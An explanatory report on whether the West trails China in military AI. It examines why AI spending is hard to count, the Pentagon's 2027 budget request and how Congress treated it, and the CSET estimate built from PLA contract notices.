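# Military AI spending and capability: is the West behind?

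## What military AI is and how states compare themselves

Military AI is the use of machine learning and autonomous systems by armed forces. Machine-learning software works out its rules from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. An autonomous system acts for a time without a person steering it. Officials, executives and analysts in the United States and Europe often argue that the West (here the United States and its European allies) is losing ground in military AI, chiefly to China. The claim is hard to test, partly because the people who make it often mean different things by it.

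### Office software, a targeting aid and a drone

The most widespread military AI is office software. The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025) runs GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its staff access to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Cameron Stanley (2026), the department's chief digital and AI officer, said in his *Written Statement for the Record* to a House subcommittee that the platform has over 1.2 million users. They use it, for instance, to look up statutes or ask for guidance on the law of armed conflict.

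Maven, a targeting aid, is used closer to the fighting than software that drafts memos, and its mistakes are more likely to kill the wrong people. When the project began in 2017, intelligence analysts were spending sixteen-hour days watching drone video for small anomalies. Maven's engineers trained models to scan the video and alert an analyst when something of interest appeared. The present version, the Maven Smart System, brings many sources of data onto one screen and has more than 50,000 users, according to Stanley. It is a decision-support system, in which the software analyses data and proposes targets or courses of action, and a person decides.

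The pilot of an ordinary small drone watches its video over a radio link, and an enemy who jams the link usually defeats the drone. A self-guiding drone carries recognition software on board. The pilot picks a target, the software tracks it, and the drone steers the last stretch on its own. A drone that can also search for a target and attack it with no further human action is an autonomous weapon. Many systems fall between these two, and an observer often cannot tell from the airframe which kind is flying.

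### Why AI has no budget line of its own

Military AI spending is spread across many accounts, most of them not labelled "AI". A defence ministry pays for a chatbot as a software licence and for Maven partly as the services of engineers who work alongside troops. A drone's guidance is included in the price of the drone, and the data centres that support all of these are bought as computing capacity.

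In 2018, Deputy Secretary of Defense Patrick Shanahan said he had no estimate of the Pentagon's AI spending because the definition of AI was so broad, according to *The Pentagon doesn't know how much it is spending on AI* (Atherton, 2018). Congress then ordered a count. The first inventory, in April 2021, found 685 projects, but it left out classified work and everything funded through the department's operations and maintenance accounts. The budget papers also did not show how much of each project's cost went to its AI component. GAO reviewed the inventory and concluded in *Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that the department could not identify its overall AI funding. In a companion report on strategies and inventory, also titled *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), GAO urged the Pentagon to draw up a roadmap for a proper count. The Pentagon later supplied the roadmap, and GAO closed the recommendation.

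Britain has the same problem. Its defence ministry was following more than 250 projects that explored AI in early 2024, but the minister James Cartlidge (2024) said in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, that their AI costs were mixed into "broader programme costs". Two years later, his successor Luke Pollard (2026) said in *Defence*, another written answer, that the ministry had awarded just two AI contracts since July 2024 but that many others contained some AI, so the two contracts are a poor measure of British military AI.

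Estimates of US spending therefore vary several-fold. The Pentagon asked for $874 million to support AI directly in fiscal year 2022. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), an advisory body that Congress created in 2018, estimated spending on "core AI" research at about $1.5 billion a year in *Foundations of Future Defense*, a chapter of its 2021 final report. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, counts at least $75 billion for AI-driven programmes since 2016, or roughly $7 billion to $8 billion a year, excluding secret programmes. These figures cover different years, but they probably differ mostly because each source counted different things as AI.

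The Pentagon's 2026 budget request was the first to give autonomy its own category, at $13.4 billion, according to Defense Daily's *DoD Says Budget Request Includes $13 Billion For Autonomy And Related Systems*. Of that, $9.4 billion was for unmanned and remotely operated aircraft, which includes the aircraft themselves as well as their software. For 2027, the Pentagon also sought money for drones, AI and other priorities through mandatory funding, which depends on a separate budget law, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

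### A ladder of evidence

Even a perfect count of military AI spending would not show which country is ahead. From least to most direct, the available evidence is spending, research papers, AI models and the chips they run on, fielded systems (working systems in the hands of units that use them), and combat results. Spending, papers, models and chips are inputs. Only fielded systems and combat results directly show a capability gap, meaning a difference in what two forces can do in the field.

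Comparisons often rely on government budgets, scientific papers and tests of public AI models because outsiders can see them. But a funded programme can fail, and the military may never use a university laboratory's research. A country's companies can also lead the world in AI while its army uses little of it. The NSCAI thought this was true of the United States in 2021, when it judged the Pentagon to be far behind the commercial sector in using AI.

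Fielding is a better guide, but states keep it more secret. A satellite photograph can show drones on an airfield, but not which software they carry or whether their crews trust it. The problem is severe for China. The National Bureau of Asian Research's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* concludes that nobody can accurately quantify how far the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, has integrated AI, because reliable information is lacking. American figures are more plentiful, but they also need careful interpretation. A count of 1.2 million users shows how many people have access to a tool, but doesn't measure how much it improves their work.

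Combat is the most informative test because an enemy is trying to make the system fail, but it is also the rarest. China has not fought a major war since 1979. When a force that uses AI does well, it usually also has good aircraft, good intelligence and trained crews, so it is hard to work out how much credit the software deserves. The armed forces hold the best records and have reasons to present them favourably. *AI and Warfare*, another chapter of the NSCAI's report, adds that advantage would depend on data, algorithms, networks and weapons, and also on the "operating concepts" with which a military uses them. Outsiders can hardly observe those concepts before a war starts.

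### Total military budgets

For scale, the following are estimates of all military spending, AI and everything else, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, in SIPRI (2026).

| Country | Spending in 2025 | Real change since 2024 | Real change since 2016 | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $954 billion | −7.5% | +11% | 3.1% |
| China (estimate) | $336 billion | +7.4% | +62% | 1.7% |
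| Russia (estimate) | $190 billion | +5.9% | +96% | 7.5% |
| Germany | $114 billion | +24% | +118% | 2.3% |
| United Kingdom | $89 billion | −2.0% | +32% | 2.4% |
| France | $68 billion | +1.5% | +21% | 2.0% |

The United States spent 2.8 times as much on its military as China, down from 3.2 times the year before. The ratio fell partly because US military aid to other countries, which SIPRI counts as the donor's spending, dropped sharply, so the change does not mean an equal cut to American forces. The European members of NATO together spent $559 billion, slightly more than China and Russia combined. The trend since 2016 gives the West more reason to worry than the totals do.

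China's figure is an estimate because its published budget is incomplete. Beijing announced about 1.78 trillion yuan for 2025, roughly $250 billion. SIPRI's figure is about a third higher because it includes items outside that budget, such as the paramilitary People's Armed Police and some military research. The Pentagon's December 2024 report to Congress on the Chinese military put actual spending in 2024 at $330 billion to $450 billion, 40 to 90 per cent above the announced budget. Even the top of that range is less than half the American total, although a dollar buys more soldiers and engineers in China than in the United States.

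None of these totals shows what share goes to AI. Russia's is especially opaque because about 79 per cent of its national defence budget for 2025 is classified.

### Three versions of the claim

People who say the West is behind in military AI may mean that its rivals spend more, build and field systems faster, or accept fewer ethical limits. Each claim needs different evidence, and one can be true while the others are false.

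Stanley made the spending claim in his May 2026 statement. Experts estimate, he told the subcommittee, that the Chinese state has invested $150 billion to $300 billion "in recent decades" in the energy and computing infrastructure behind AI, against tens of billions in coordinated US federal investment. He did not name the experts. The infrastructure is not specifically military, and the comparison sets one government against another in an industry where American companies supply most of the money. Earlier in the same statement he put private investment in AI infrastructure at more than $400 billion in 2025 alone. On his own figures, then, it is hard to see the United States as outspent. (Those who rely on the PLA's published contracts at least have military purchases in view.)

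Stanley did not think the United States was slow, either. He said its forces "excel at adoption and fielding". Nicolas Chaillan, a former Air Force software chief discussed below, is the best-known proponent of the claim that rivals build and field AI faster.

The NSCAI argued that rivals would accept fewer limits. A draft of its report rejected a treaty against autonomous weapons, arguing that Russian or Chinese commitments "likely would be empty ones" (Klare, 2021, *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*). This is a prediction about behaviour under a treaty that does not exist, and budgets cannot confirm or refute it. The commission did not apply its distrust consistently, since the executive summary of its *Final Report* advised Washington to seek promises from the same two governments that only humans would authorise the use of nuclear weapons.

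The British House of Commons Defence Committee reported in January 2025 that the US and Chinese governments each spent four times as much on AI as Britain's, according to Rozouvan and Barton in *UK Parliament Defence Committee says country's use of AI in defence underdeveloped*. By that measure, Britain trails the US, its main ally, by as much as it trails China.

### The 2021 commission

The NSCAI's final report did more than any other document to make the claim respectable. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired the fifteen-member commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, was vice chair. They wrote in their *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair* that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". They called China an AI peer in many areas and a leader in some applications, and wanted the Pentagon "AI-ready" by 2025. The commission held that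 China could overtake the United States as the world's AI leader within a decade "if current trends do not change", and that the US armed forces could lose their technical edge in the same period unless they adopted AI faster.

Much of the evidence concerned American shortcomings such as old computer systems, slow purchasing and too few skilled staff. The commission urged the Pentagon to raise its AI research budget to at least $8 billion a year, and used a projection to argue that adoption would lag without a large increase. According to a note under the chart, flaws in the budget data left "significant, difficult to estimate margins of error". The NSCAI based its account of the danger partly on the views of senior officers, including General Joseph Dunford, who had testified in 2017 that the United States would lose its ability to project power within five years. That date passed in 2022,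 and in 2026 US forces were conducting a large air campaign against Iran. The commission presented such warnings as conditional on unchanged trends, so they cannot simply be called wrong, but they are also difficult to test. Its members included senior executives of Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, companies with an interest in selling computing services to the government, which is a reason to check the commission's argument but does not refute it.

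Officials largely agreed with this assessment. Lloyd Austin, then secretary of defence, said in July 2021 that China intended to dominate AI by 2030 and that the United States would compete without cutting corners "on safety, security, or ethics". That December his deputy announced the post of chief digital and AI officer, which Stanley later held.

### Chaillan's claim

Chaillan, the first chief software officer of the US Air Force, left in September 2021. The following month he told the *Financial Times*, "We have no competing fighting chance against China in 15 to 20 years," and called the matter "already a done deal". DW's *US has lost AI race with China, ex-Pentagon chief says* (2021) repeated the remark under a headline that overstated his role.

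He based his claim mostly on what he had seen at work, according to TWZ's *Ex-Air Force Tech Boss Eviscerates Pentagon For Already Losing The AI Race*. He said the department put inexperienced officers in charge of large computing projects, some government cyber defences were at "kindergarten level", and Google was reluctant to work with the military while Chinese companies served their state. In an interview with The Washington Times (2021), he added that SpaceX could update its software in a day while the government needed one to five years, and complained that 50 to 60 per cent of AI funding went on ethics. He gave no source for that share, and it is hard to see how anyone could have calculated it, since auditors found a few months later that the Pentagon could not total its AI funding.

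Chaillan was well placed to judge American bureaucracy, and his complaints about it match the commission's. He said much less about what the PLA had in service. He mentioned classified material when he complained that technology workers who despise the US military but accept their companies' business with China "don't see what we see", but he did not describe the material.

Breaking Defense's *'Absolutely Not True'* (2021) reported that the Army's chief information officer, Raj Iyer, called the assessment "absolutely not true". Iyer pointed to the Pentagon's ties with industry and allies, said that the Chinese were "operating in a vacuum", and insisted that the United States had the best AI technology. He granted that China was good at using AI to control its population. Iyer was mainly comparing the two countries' technology, whereas Chaillan had complained that the Pentagon was slow to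 put technology to use, so both could have been right. The Air Force was more conciliatory, and The Washington Times (2021) reported two days after its first article that the Air Force secretary, Frank Kendall, had met Chaillan to discuss his recommendations.

Within days, Chaillan restated his position. "I never said we lost the AI war," he wrote, adding that the country would lose it "if we don't wake up". This is much weaker than "a done deal" and close to what the commission had said in March.

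### The security dilemma and two kinds of race

States act on such beliefs whether or not they are true. A security dilemma arises when one state's defensive steps look threatening to another, whose response leaves both less secure. The political scientist John Herz coined the term in 1950. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is worse where outsiders cannot tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Much military AI is hard to tell apart in this way, since software that picks out approaching vehicles for a defender can do the same for an attacker. Secrecy about which systems are in service worsens the dilemma, because planners must guess what a rival has and most would rather overestimate it.

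The response can be an arms race over quantity, as with battleships before 1914. Each side counts the other's stock and builds more. This is expensive, but a state that falls behind can often catch up by building, and negotiators who want a limit have something to count.

A race to deploy first works differently, because the reward goes to whoever has a usable system soonest. The NSCAI believed that AI was such a race, writing that advances in it "confer significant first-mover advantages". A commander who accepts that will see time spent on test and evaluation (the checks that show whether a system works, and where it fails) as time given to the enemy. The commission itself wanted more testing, and warned that unchecked use of autonomous weapons could cause unintended escalation. But a government can enter a race to deploy without spending more, by approving systems earlier, and comparing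 budgets will not reveal this.

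## The Pentagon's 2027 budget request and the problem of counting AI

In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for $1.45 trillion for fiscal year 2027, which runs from October 2026 to September 2027. The request included $102.5 billion for "Next Generation Technology and Autonomy", more than Britain spent on its entire military in 2025. Less than half of that sum carries an AI label, some of it would cover several years, and Congress had granted none of it by early December, so it is a poor guide to whether the United States outspends its rivals on military AI.

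### What the $102.5 billion would buy

The Pentagon split the section into four parts in the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026). It requested $53.6 billion for "Drone Dominance", an initiative to buy autonomous systems and expand the industry that makes them, and $46 billion for AI infrastructure, mainly chips and data centres. Another $2.4 billion is for "AI-enabled deterrence", which the public text describes only as money to "accelerate disruptive capabilities". The remaining $500 million is for priority projects under the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy, including software for intelligence reports, cyber operations and maintenance.

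The drone money breaks down further.

| Part of the drone request | Amount | What it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases and industrial demand | $16.85 billion | Uncrewed systems for the air, the ground, the sea surface and under water |
| Counter-drone systems | $14.4 billion | Interceptors and fixed and mobile defences, with protection for more than 250 sites |
| Contested logistics | $13.53 billion | Leased sites, thousands of container platforms and commercial transport to keep drones supplied under attack |
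| Collaborative autonomy | $4.5 billion | Software, controls and testing that let many machines work together |
| Training and force generation | $4.32 billion | Operators, planners, exercises and upkeep |

Only collaborative autonomy, about 8 per cent of the total, is mainly for software. Many of the drones under "purchases" may carry recognition software, but the public description doesn't give a number, and the same category would also fund drones that a pilot steers by radio throughout the flight.

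The $46 billion is easier to count as AI spending, though it would buy computing capacity that isn't tied to a particular military use. The same machines could run a targeting aid or draft memos. The Pentagon complained that its organisations had been buying clusters of graphics processors, the chips that train and run most AI models, piecemeal and wastefully. It proposed a shared, largely government-owned pool of computing power, with regional centres at home and abroad and containerised computers for units in the field.

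### Six AI budgets from one table

An analyst who wants a single figure for AI has to decide which of these lines to include. The following totals all come from the same $102.5 billion.

| What counts as AI | Lines included | Total |
|---|---|---|
| AI applications | Deterrence and priority projects | $2.9 billion |
| Applications and drone coordination | The above plus collaborative autonomy | $7.4 billion |
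| Everything with an AI label | Infrastructure, deterrence and priority projects | $48.9 billion |
| AI labels and drone coordination | The above plus collaborative autonomy | $53.4 billion |
| AI and the machines it might guide | The above plus drone purchases | $70.3 billion |
| The whole section | All lines | $102.5 billion |

The largest total is 35 times the smallest. The low totals leave out the computers the software needs to run. The high totals include shipping containers and guns for shooting down enemy drones, which few people would call AI, although a force that wants to fight with thousands of autonomous machines does need to move and protect them. Which total to use depends on what it is being compared with. The fairest match for a count of another army's AI software contracts is $7.4 billion, but $53.4 billion is better if the rival's figure includes data centres. Comparing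 the whole budget section with a list of software contracts would make the American lead look many times larger than the evidence allows.

Sorting the money by type of account gives another answer. The Pentagon put all of the drone money, the deterrence money and the priority projects into research and development accounts, for a total of $56.5 billion. By that method, the request contains seven times the $8 billion a year that the NSCAI wanted for AI research, even though the total covers leased warehouses and operator training. The method would also miss the entire computing plan, because the Pentagon put $12.3 billion of that money into operations and $33.7 billion into procurement. Of the procurement money, $29.5 billion is on a budget line labeled only "Major Equipment, OSD" (the Office of the Secretary of Defense).

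A comparison with a rival's annual spending should use a yearly figure, but the Pentagon called the drone money a "multi-year investment" and published no yearly schedule with it. If the Pentagon spread the $53.6 billion evenly over five years, it would spend under $11 billion a year on drones. The whole section would then total less than $60 billion in its first year, even if all the other money in it were spent that year.

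Drone spending also has more than one total. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reports $75 billion for drones and counter-drone technology across the full request, over $20 billion more than the Drone Dominance line.

### The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group

Nearly all of the drone request would go through one small office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG). It works with companies and US special operations forces to test drones and the software that coordinates them. It absorbed Replicator, an earlier programme to buy thousands of cheap drones. The group received $225.9 million in 2026, and the Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion for 2027, roughly 240 times as much. Bloomberg Government thought this was probably the largest one-year rise for any defence programme or office.

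Only $1 billion of the group's $54.6 billion was in the base budget, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG*. The other $53.6 billion is the Drone Dominance money, listed under the name of the group that receives it. Adding the group's budget to the $102.5 billion section therefore counts that $53.6 billion twice.

Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who directs force structure and resources for the Joint Staff, defended using a research account for what looks like a list of purchases. He told reporters that the Pentagon was not "buying one set baseline" to procure forever and expected to keep changing what it bought. That is a sensible way to buy technology that goes out of date within months, but it leaves Congress with little to check. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, criticises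 the wider package on the same grounds in *Tracking FY 2027 Defense Appropriations, Reconciliation, and the Supplemental Request*. About 70 per cent of the money would go to accounts that the secretary's own office manages, with little public explanation of what it would buy.

### Request, appropriation and obligation

A request is what a department asks for, and an appropriation is what Congress then grants by law. The department obligates the money when it commits to pay, usually by signing a contract, but it can make the payment much later. Congress also passes an annual defence authorisation act, which sets policy and implies a level of funding but does not provide the money.

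The Pentagon requested all $102.5 billion as mandatory funding, part of a $350 billion package that depended on a separate reconciliation law. Reconciliation lets a budget bill pass the Senate with a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. Jules Hurst, then the acting comptroller, told reporters that the Pentagon had used it for one-off increases and fast-changing technology, and because this would give it "more flexibility on when we obligate those funds". According to CSIS, the White House budget office also had a political reason, which was to raise defence spending without agreeing to matching increases for other departments.

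The three stages can be far apart, so a large appropriation in one year does not mean that the Pentagon has bought anything on that scale by the end of it. In July 2025 Congress granted about $157 billion for defence through reconciliation, which the Pentagon may obligate until fiscal year 2029. Almost a year later it had obligated only half, the Senate Appropriations Committee complained in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. The committee saw this as evidence that one-time money works badly. Hurst would presumably see it as the flexibility he wanted.

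### What Congress did with the request

Some Republicans doubted the plan from the start. Ken Calvert, who chairs the House subcommittee on defence appropriations, told Air Force officials in April that priority needs belonged "either in the base budget or in the supplemental", according to the Congressional Research Service. The supplemental was a separate request, mostly for the costs of the war with Iran. By June Senate appropriators were also playing down the chances of a reconciliation bill, as Novelly reported in *‘A terrible risk’* (2026).

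The House Appropriations Committee's bill gave DAWG the $1 billion from the base request but none of the other $53.6 billion, according to the committee's summary, *Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026). It gave $1.4 billion to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which works on defence against drones. The summary lists "applied artificial intelligence" among the technologies that would get "maximum support", but gives no figure for it.

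By August three of the four congressional defence committees had published their versions, and none included the $350 billion. Forecast International's *How Congress Is Reshaping the Pentagon’s FY27 Spending Plans* (2026) listed DAWG first among the biggest losses if the package failed. Republicans were by then discussing a reconciliation bill with $60 billion for defence, mainly to replace munitions that the Iran war had used up. Even this smaller bill stalled when the Senate postponed its vote on the budget resolution that had to come first.

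The Democrats won both chambers in the November midterm elections, Forecast International reported, so from January the Republicans will no longer have the majorities needed to pass a party-line bill. Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said a $350 billion reconciliation bill was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026).

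Senate appropriators tried to save part of the package. Their draft of 16 November moved nearly $69 billion of the requested mandatory money into the annual bill, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary, *Defense, 2027*. The bill totals $1,072.7 billion, $25 million less than the administration's annual request, so every addition displaced something else. To free up cash, the senators chose to pay for several warships in instalments. Munitions were the first priority, with $40.6 billion for multiyear missile contracts. When the committee released the text, Mitch McConnell, who chairs the defence subcommittee, said that deterrence was "bigger than one-time surges of cash" (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026).

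The senators' draft gives drones and counter-drone systems a combined $6.2 billion. That includes an additional $3 billion for DAWG's work and $2 billion for the counter-drone task force, which the senators spread across the armed services instead of leaving it with one office. If the draft also keeps the $1 billion from the base request, DAWG's efforts would get about $4 billion. That is 93 per cent less than the Pentagon asked for but nearly 18 times what the group had in 2026, so the same draft could accurately be described as a cut or an expansion.

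AI did worse than drones. The summary and the explanatory statement each open with a list of areas the senators chose to strengthen, including munitions, drones, shipbuilding and alliances, and neither list includes AI. The detailed tables may still fund some of the $46 billion computing plan under another name, since much of it had no AI label in the Pentagon's own budget lines. But the senators plainly did not give the plan the same priority as missiles.

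The draft, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), is not law. It carries a notice that it is for the committee's use in preparation for markup, when members amend and vote on it. Meanwhile, the government was running on stopgap funding that expired on 11 December. "I'm not hearing anybody talking about actually getting the appropriation bills done," Senator Mike Rounds said in November (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*).

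In the first week of December, the funding talks were about missiles and whether to stop paying for offensive operations against Iran (Rosenberg, *Congress Struggles to Finalize a Plan to Avert a Shutdown*, 2026). At a conference, President Trump repeated the call for $1.5 trillion, but officials there hoped for a smaller sum, which Hurst put at $45 billion, to rebuild munitions stocks (Cohen, *BGOV Budget*, 2026). On 8 December House appropriators introduced another stopgap, to run until 19 March 2027 (Smith, *House Appropriators Introduce CR Through March 19, 2027*, 2026). It includes full-year funding for Congress, military construction and veterans (House Appropriations Committee, *Committee Releases Bipartisan Measure to Keep Government Open*, 2026), but not for the main defence bill.

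A stopgap holds programmes at the previous year's level. CSIS explains that under one, the Pentagon cannot start new programmes or raise production rates unless Congress writes in an exception, and money from the 2025 reconciliation law does not renew. So until a defence bill passes, DAWG can expect new money at a rate of at most about $225.9 million a year. The $54.6 billion is what the Pentagon wanted in April, and it overstates what the United States is spending on autonomous weapons through this office in late 2026 by a factor of at least several dozen, and probably far more.

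### Money that the count misses

The section also leaves out a good deal of AI, some of which appears elsewhere in the same request. The Department of War overview includes $1 billion under "Defense Industrial Base" for a fund that could invest in AI hardware, among other things, and $50 million under "Maritime Superiority" for an uncrewed ship.

Larger sums sit within weapons programmes in the annual budget. The Pentagon asked for $2.58 billion for the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, an uncrewed jet meant to fly alongside crewed fighters, and $1.75 billion for the MQ-25, an uncrewed aircraft that flies from carriers. The Congressional Research Service lists both with other aircraft and gives no separate figure for their autonomy software. If a fifth of the Collaborative Combat Aircraft money went on its software, that alone would match the $500 million line for priority AI projects.

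Armed forces also buy software as a service. Adam Lackey works for Onebrief, which sells AI planning software to US commands, and argues for more money for such products. The Pentagon pays for most command software from operations and maintenance accounts, according to *The Pentagon’s AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* (Lackey, 2026), because its dedicated software appropriation is still a limited pilot. AI tools therefore compete with flying hours and repairs for money from these accounts, which the Iran war had drained. Lackey wanted Congress to add an explicit line for AI software to the June supplemental, where the closest item was $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy".

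Lackey discloses the company's commercial interest, and the account of how the Pentagon buys software is useful despite it. But the account doesn't show that the Pentagon is buying less AI, because a commander short of money could keep the software and cancel an exercise. A separate budget line would at least let outsiders see which one the commander cut.

Nobody outside government can estimate the classified share, because the totals for entirely secret programmes are not public. The Pentagon withheld the details of the $2.4 billion for deterrence and part of the drone plan, but published the totals.

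### Earlier totals and the unfinished inventory

The older figures are also a poor baseline because they cover different things. The Pentagon sought $874 million for direct AI support in 2022, $13.4 billion for autonomy in 2026 and $102.5 billion for technology and autonomy in 2027. The 2026 figure was mostly for uncrewed aircraft, including the airframes, while the 2027 section leaves out the biggest aircraft programmes and adds data centres, logistics and defences against drones. The 117-fold rise from the 2022 figure to the 2027 figure therefore doesn't reliably measure growth in AI spending. The narrower counts of the 2027 section, $2.9 billion and $7.4 billion, are three to eight times the 2022 figure. The computing plan would be a large addition by any definition, if Congress funded it.

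A full inventory of the Pentagon's AI work would give analysts a consistent series, and GAO, the auditor that works for Congress, has been pressing for one since 2022. GAO found that the Pentagon's nine AI-related strategies and plans did not fully describe the resources involved. The Pentagon accepted all seven of GAO's recommendations and issued a common vocabulary for AI work in September 2023. It supplied a roadmap for the inventory only after the White House budget office had asked for a plan to capture AI investments, and GAO closed that recommendation without waiting for a finished count.

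The Pentagon's general bookkeeping gives little reason to expect a reliable count of AI spending soon. In November 2026 the department failed its ninth audit, according to Newsroom America, and it now aims to pass in 2028. One of GAO's seven recommendations, that the Pentagon settle which of its organisations is responsible for what in AI, also remains open. Officials told GAO in August 2026 that they were still coordinating the paperwork and expected to finish by April 2027.

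## Chinese army contracts and the claim that China matches US spending

The claim that China spends as much as the United States on military AI goes back mainly to one estimate. *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), estimated the PLA's spending at $1.6 billion to $2.7 billion a year and judged it "likely on par" with the Pentagon's. The lower figure comes from contracts that the PLA and its suppliers had published. These contracts are good evidence of what the PLA was buying in 2020, but weak evidence of how much it spent.

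### From 343 contracts to $1.6 billion

The PLA and China's state-owned defence companies publish many of their purchase notices so that suppliers can bid. CSET collected 66,207 of these notices from April to November 2020. Of these, 21,086 announced a contract to supply equipment, and 18,354 of those were public. The goods ranged from toilet seats and ball bearings to armed drones.

Fedasiuk and colleagues searched the contract names for 14 keywords, such as "intelligent", "unmanned", "algorithm" and "robot", and found 523 matches. They read these and excluded 180 that had no clear connection to AI, such as "intelligent welding systems". That left 343 contracts, or 1.9 per cent of the public total.

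Only 205 of these contracts gave a price, and together they came to about $49 million. The average was about $240,000 and the largest was $3 million. An endnote gives the total as 3.5 billion yuan, which is ten times too high. To estimate a national total, the researchers applied the 1.9 per cent to the PLA's whole equipment budget.

| Step | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Official Chinese defence budget | $209 billion | Beijing's announcement for 2021 |
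| Share spent on equipment | 41% | Official breakdown for 2017, the latest available |
| Equipment budget | $86 billion | First figure times the second |
| Share related to AI | 1.9% | Count of public contracts, April to November 2020 |
| AI spending | $1.6 billion | Equipment budget times the AI share |

The calculation treats a percentage of contracts as a percentage of money. If AI contracts are typically smaller than others, such as those for ship engines, the result is too high. The calculation also assumes that non-public purchases resemble public ones, and most of the equipment budget is spent on non-public purchases. If all 18,354 public contracts had been as large on average as the AI ones, they would have totalled $4.4 billion, or $6.6 billion over a full year, which is less than 8 per cent of that budget.

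Fedasiuk and colleagues stated the second assumption in their sentence about the $1.6 billion, which begins "If public contracts reflect how the PLA prioritizes different emerging technologies". They called the result a floor because they expected the most expensive AI projects to be secret. But $1.6 billion could be too high as well as too low, because they observed only the $49 million and estimated the rest.

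### Where the $2.7 billion came from

The upper figure comes from an older CSET paper, *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending* (Acharya and Arnold, 2019), and measures something else. Acharya and Arnold started with 308.8 billion yuan of 2018 government science spending for which China's finance ministry had stated no purpose. They assumed that all of it might be military and that about 60 per cent of it paid for research and development. They had no data on how much military research concerned AI, so they used a range of 1 to 10 per cent from their work on civilian programmes. This gave an estimate of $0.3 billion to $2.7 billion for military AI research and development.

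Acharya and Arnold thought it highly unlikely that all the unassigned money was military. They rated their certainty about the defence figure "very low" and asked readers not to cite such figures in isolation.

The low end of the $1.6 billion to $2.7 billion range is therefore an estimate of equipment purchases in 2020, while the high end is an upper limit on research spending in 2018. Calculating total spending would require adding purchases and research, then subtracting any overlap.

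### Two American totals

Fedasiuk and colleagues compared their range for China with analyses of the Pentagon's 2020 budget. These put US spending at $0.8 billion to $1.3 billion for AI, with another $1.7 billion to $3.5 billion for unmanned and autonomous systems. Which country is ahead depends on whether the US total includes those systems.

| US spending counted | United States | China (estimate) | Who leads |
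|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | $0.8–1.3 billion | $1.6–2.7 billion | China, by 1.2 to 3.4 times |
| AI plus unmanned and autonomous systems | $2.5–4.8 billion | $1.6–2.7 billion | Probably the United States, by up to 3 times |

The second comparison is fairer because the researchers searched for Chinese contracts on autonomy as well as AI, as they acknowledged in an endnote, and 121 of their 343 contracts were for drones and other vehicles. Without the vehicle contracts, the AI share falls to 1.2 per cent and the estimate to about $1.0 billion, which is within the American range for AI alone. The two countries are therefore roughly level if only AI is counted, and the US leads if autonomy is included for both. China is clearly ahead only if autonomy is counted for China but not for the US.

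The American figures are also uncertain. Konaev, Chahal and colleagues (2020) report in *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI* that the lower ones match what the Pentagon requested for fiscal year 2021. When they searched the Pentagon's research budgets for AI keywords, they counted a total of $5.9 billion to $11.6 billion for 2018 to 2020, depending on the method. Even the low end is about $2 billion a year for research alone, more than the top estimate in the comparison above.

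For autonomy, Konaev and colleagues searched for several of the words later used on the Chinese contracts, including "algorithm", "automatic", "robot" and "unmanned". Fedasiuk worked on both studies. Their lowest total was $14.3 billion over three years, or nearly $4.8 billion a year, three times the estimate for China. They warned that a keyword search can include a large programme in which AI plays a small part, and preferred to treat the totals as a sign of priorities. The same warning applies to the estimate for China.

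### How far the estimate could move

The estimate is probably too low because of secrecy. About 2,700 of the award notices were confidential or secret, and the biggest programmes may never have appeared in any notice. Only 15 of the 343 contracts concerned command and control, although Chinese military writers consider it very important. Fedasiuk and colleagues suspected that the important projects in that field were classified.

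The spending estimate depends even more on which buyers are counted. The PLA's five service branches, which buy equipment for operations, awarded a fifth of the public contracts but more than half of the AI ones. Most of the other contracts came from state-owned defence companies, which buy parts for the products they sell and do not draw directly on the PLA's equipment budget. Applying each group's AI share to the same $86 billion gives very different estimates.

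| Contracts counted | AI share | Implied spending |
|---|---|---|
| All buyers | 1.9% | $1.6 billion |
| The five service branches | 5.0% | $4.3 billion |
| State companies, institutes and other buyers | 1.1% | $0.9 billion |

The label "intelligent" is loose. The researchers counted automatic weather monitoring, "intelligent" power distribution and off-the-shelf drones as related to AI, and the cheapest contract on their list was for a $1,300 alarm with sound and lights. They checked their classifications with Elicit, an AI research assistant, which agreed with half of them at first and with 62 per cent after the researchers revised some labels. Another team would probably have produced a noticeably different list.

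However, prices are lower in China, so converting at market exchange rates understates what the PLA gets for its money. An endnote in the study puts the yuan's purchasing power at more than four times the dollar's, which can't be right. The OECD data it cites presumably show that about four yuan bought as much in China as a dollar did in America, at a time when a dollar exchanged for about seven yuan. Adjusting for that difference would raise the $1.6 billion by roughly two-thirds. But the adjustment would be too large for imported goods such as advanced chips, which are no cheaper for China than for anyone else.

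*Estimating China's Defense Spending* (2024) puts total military spending in 2024 at $471 billion for China and about $1.3 trillion for the United States, after adjusting for price differences and including spending outside the official defence budgets. Including that extra spending raises China's total relative to the US total by less than many people assume, because it makes up about 30 per cent of the total in both countries.

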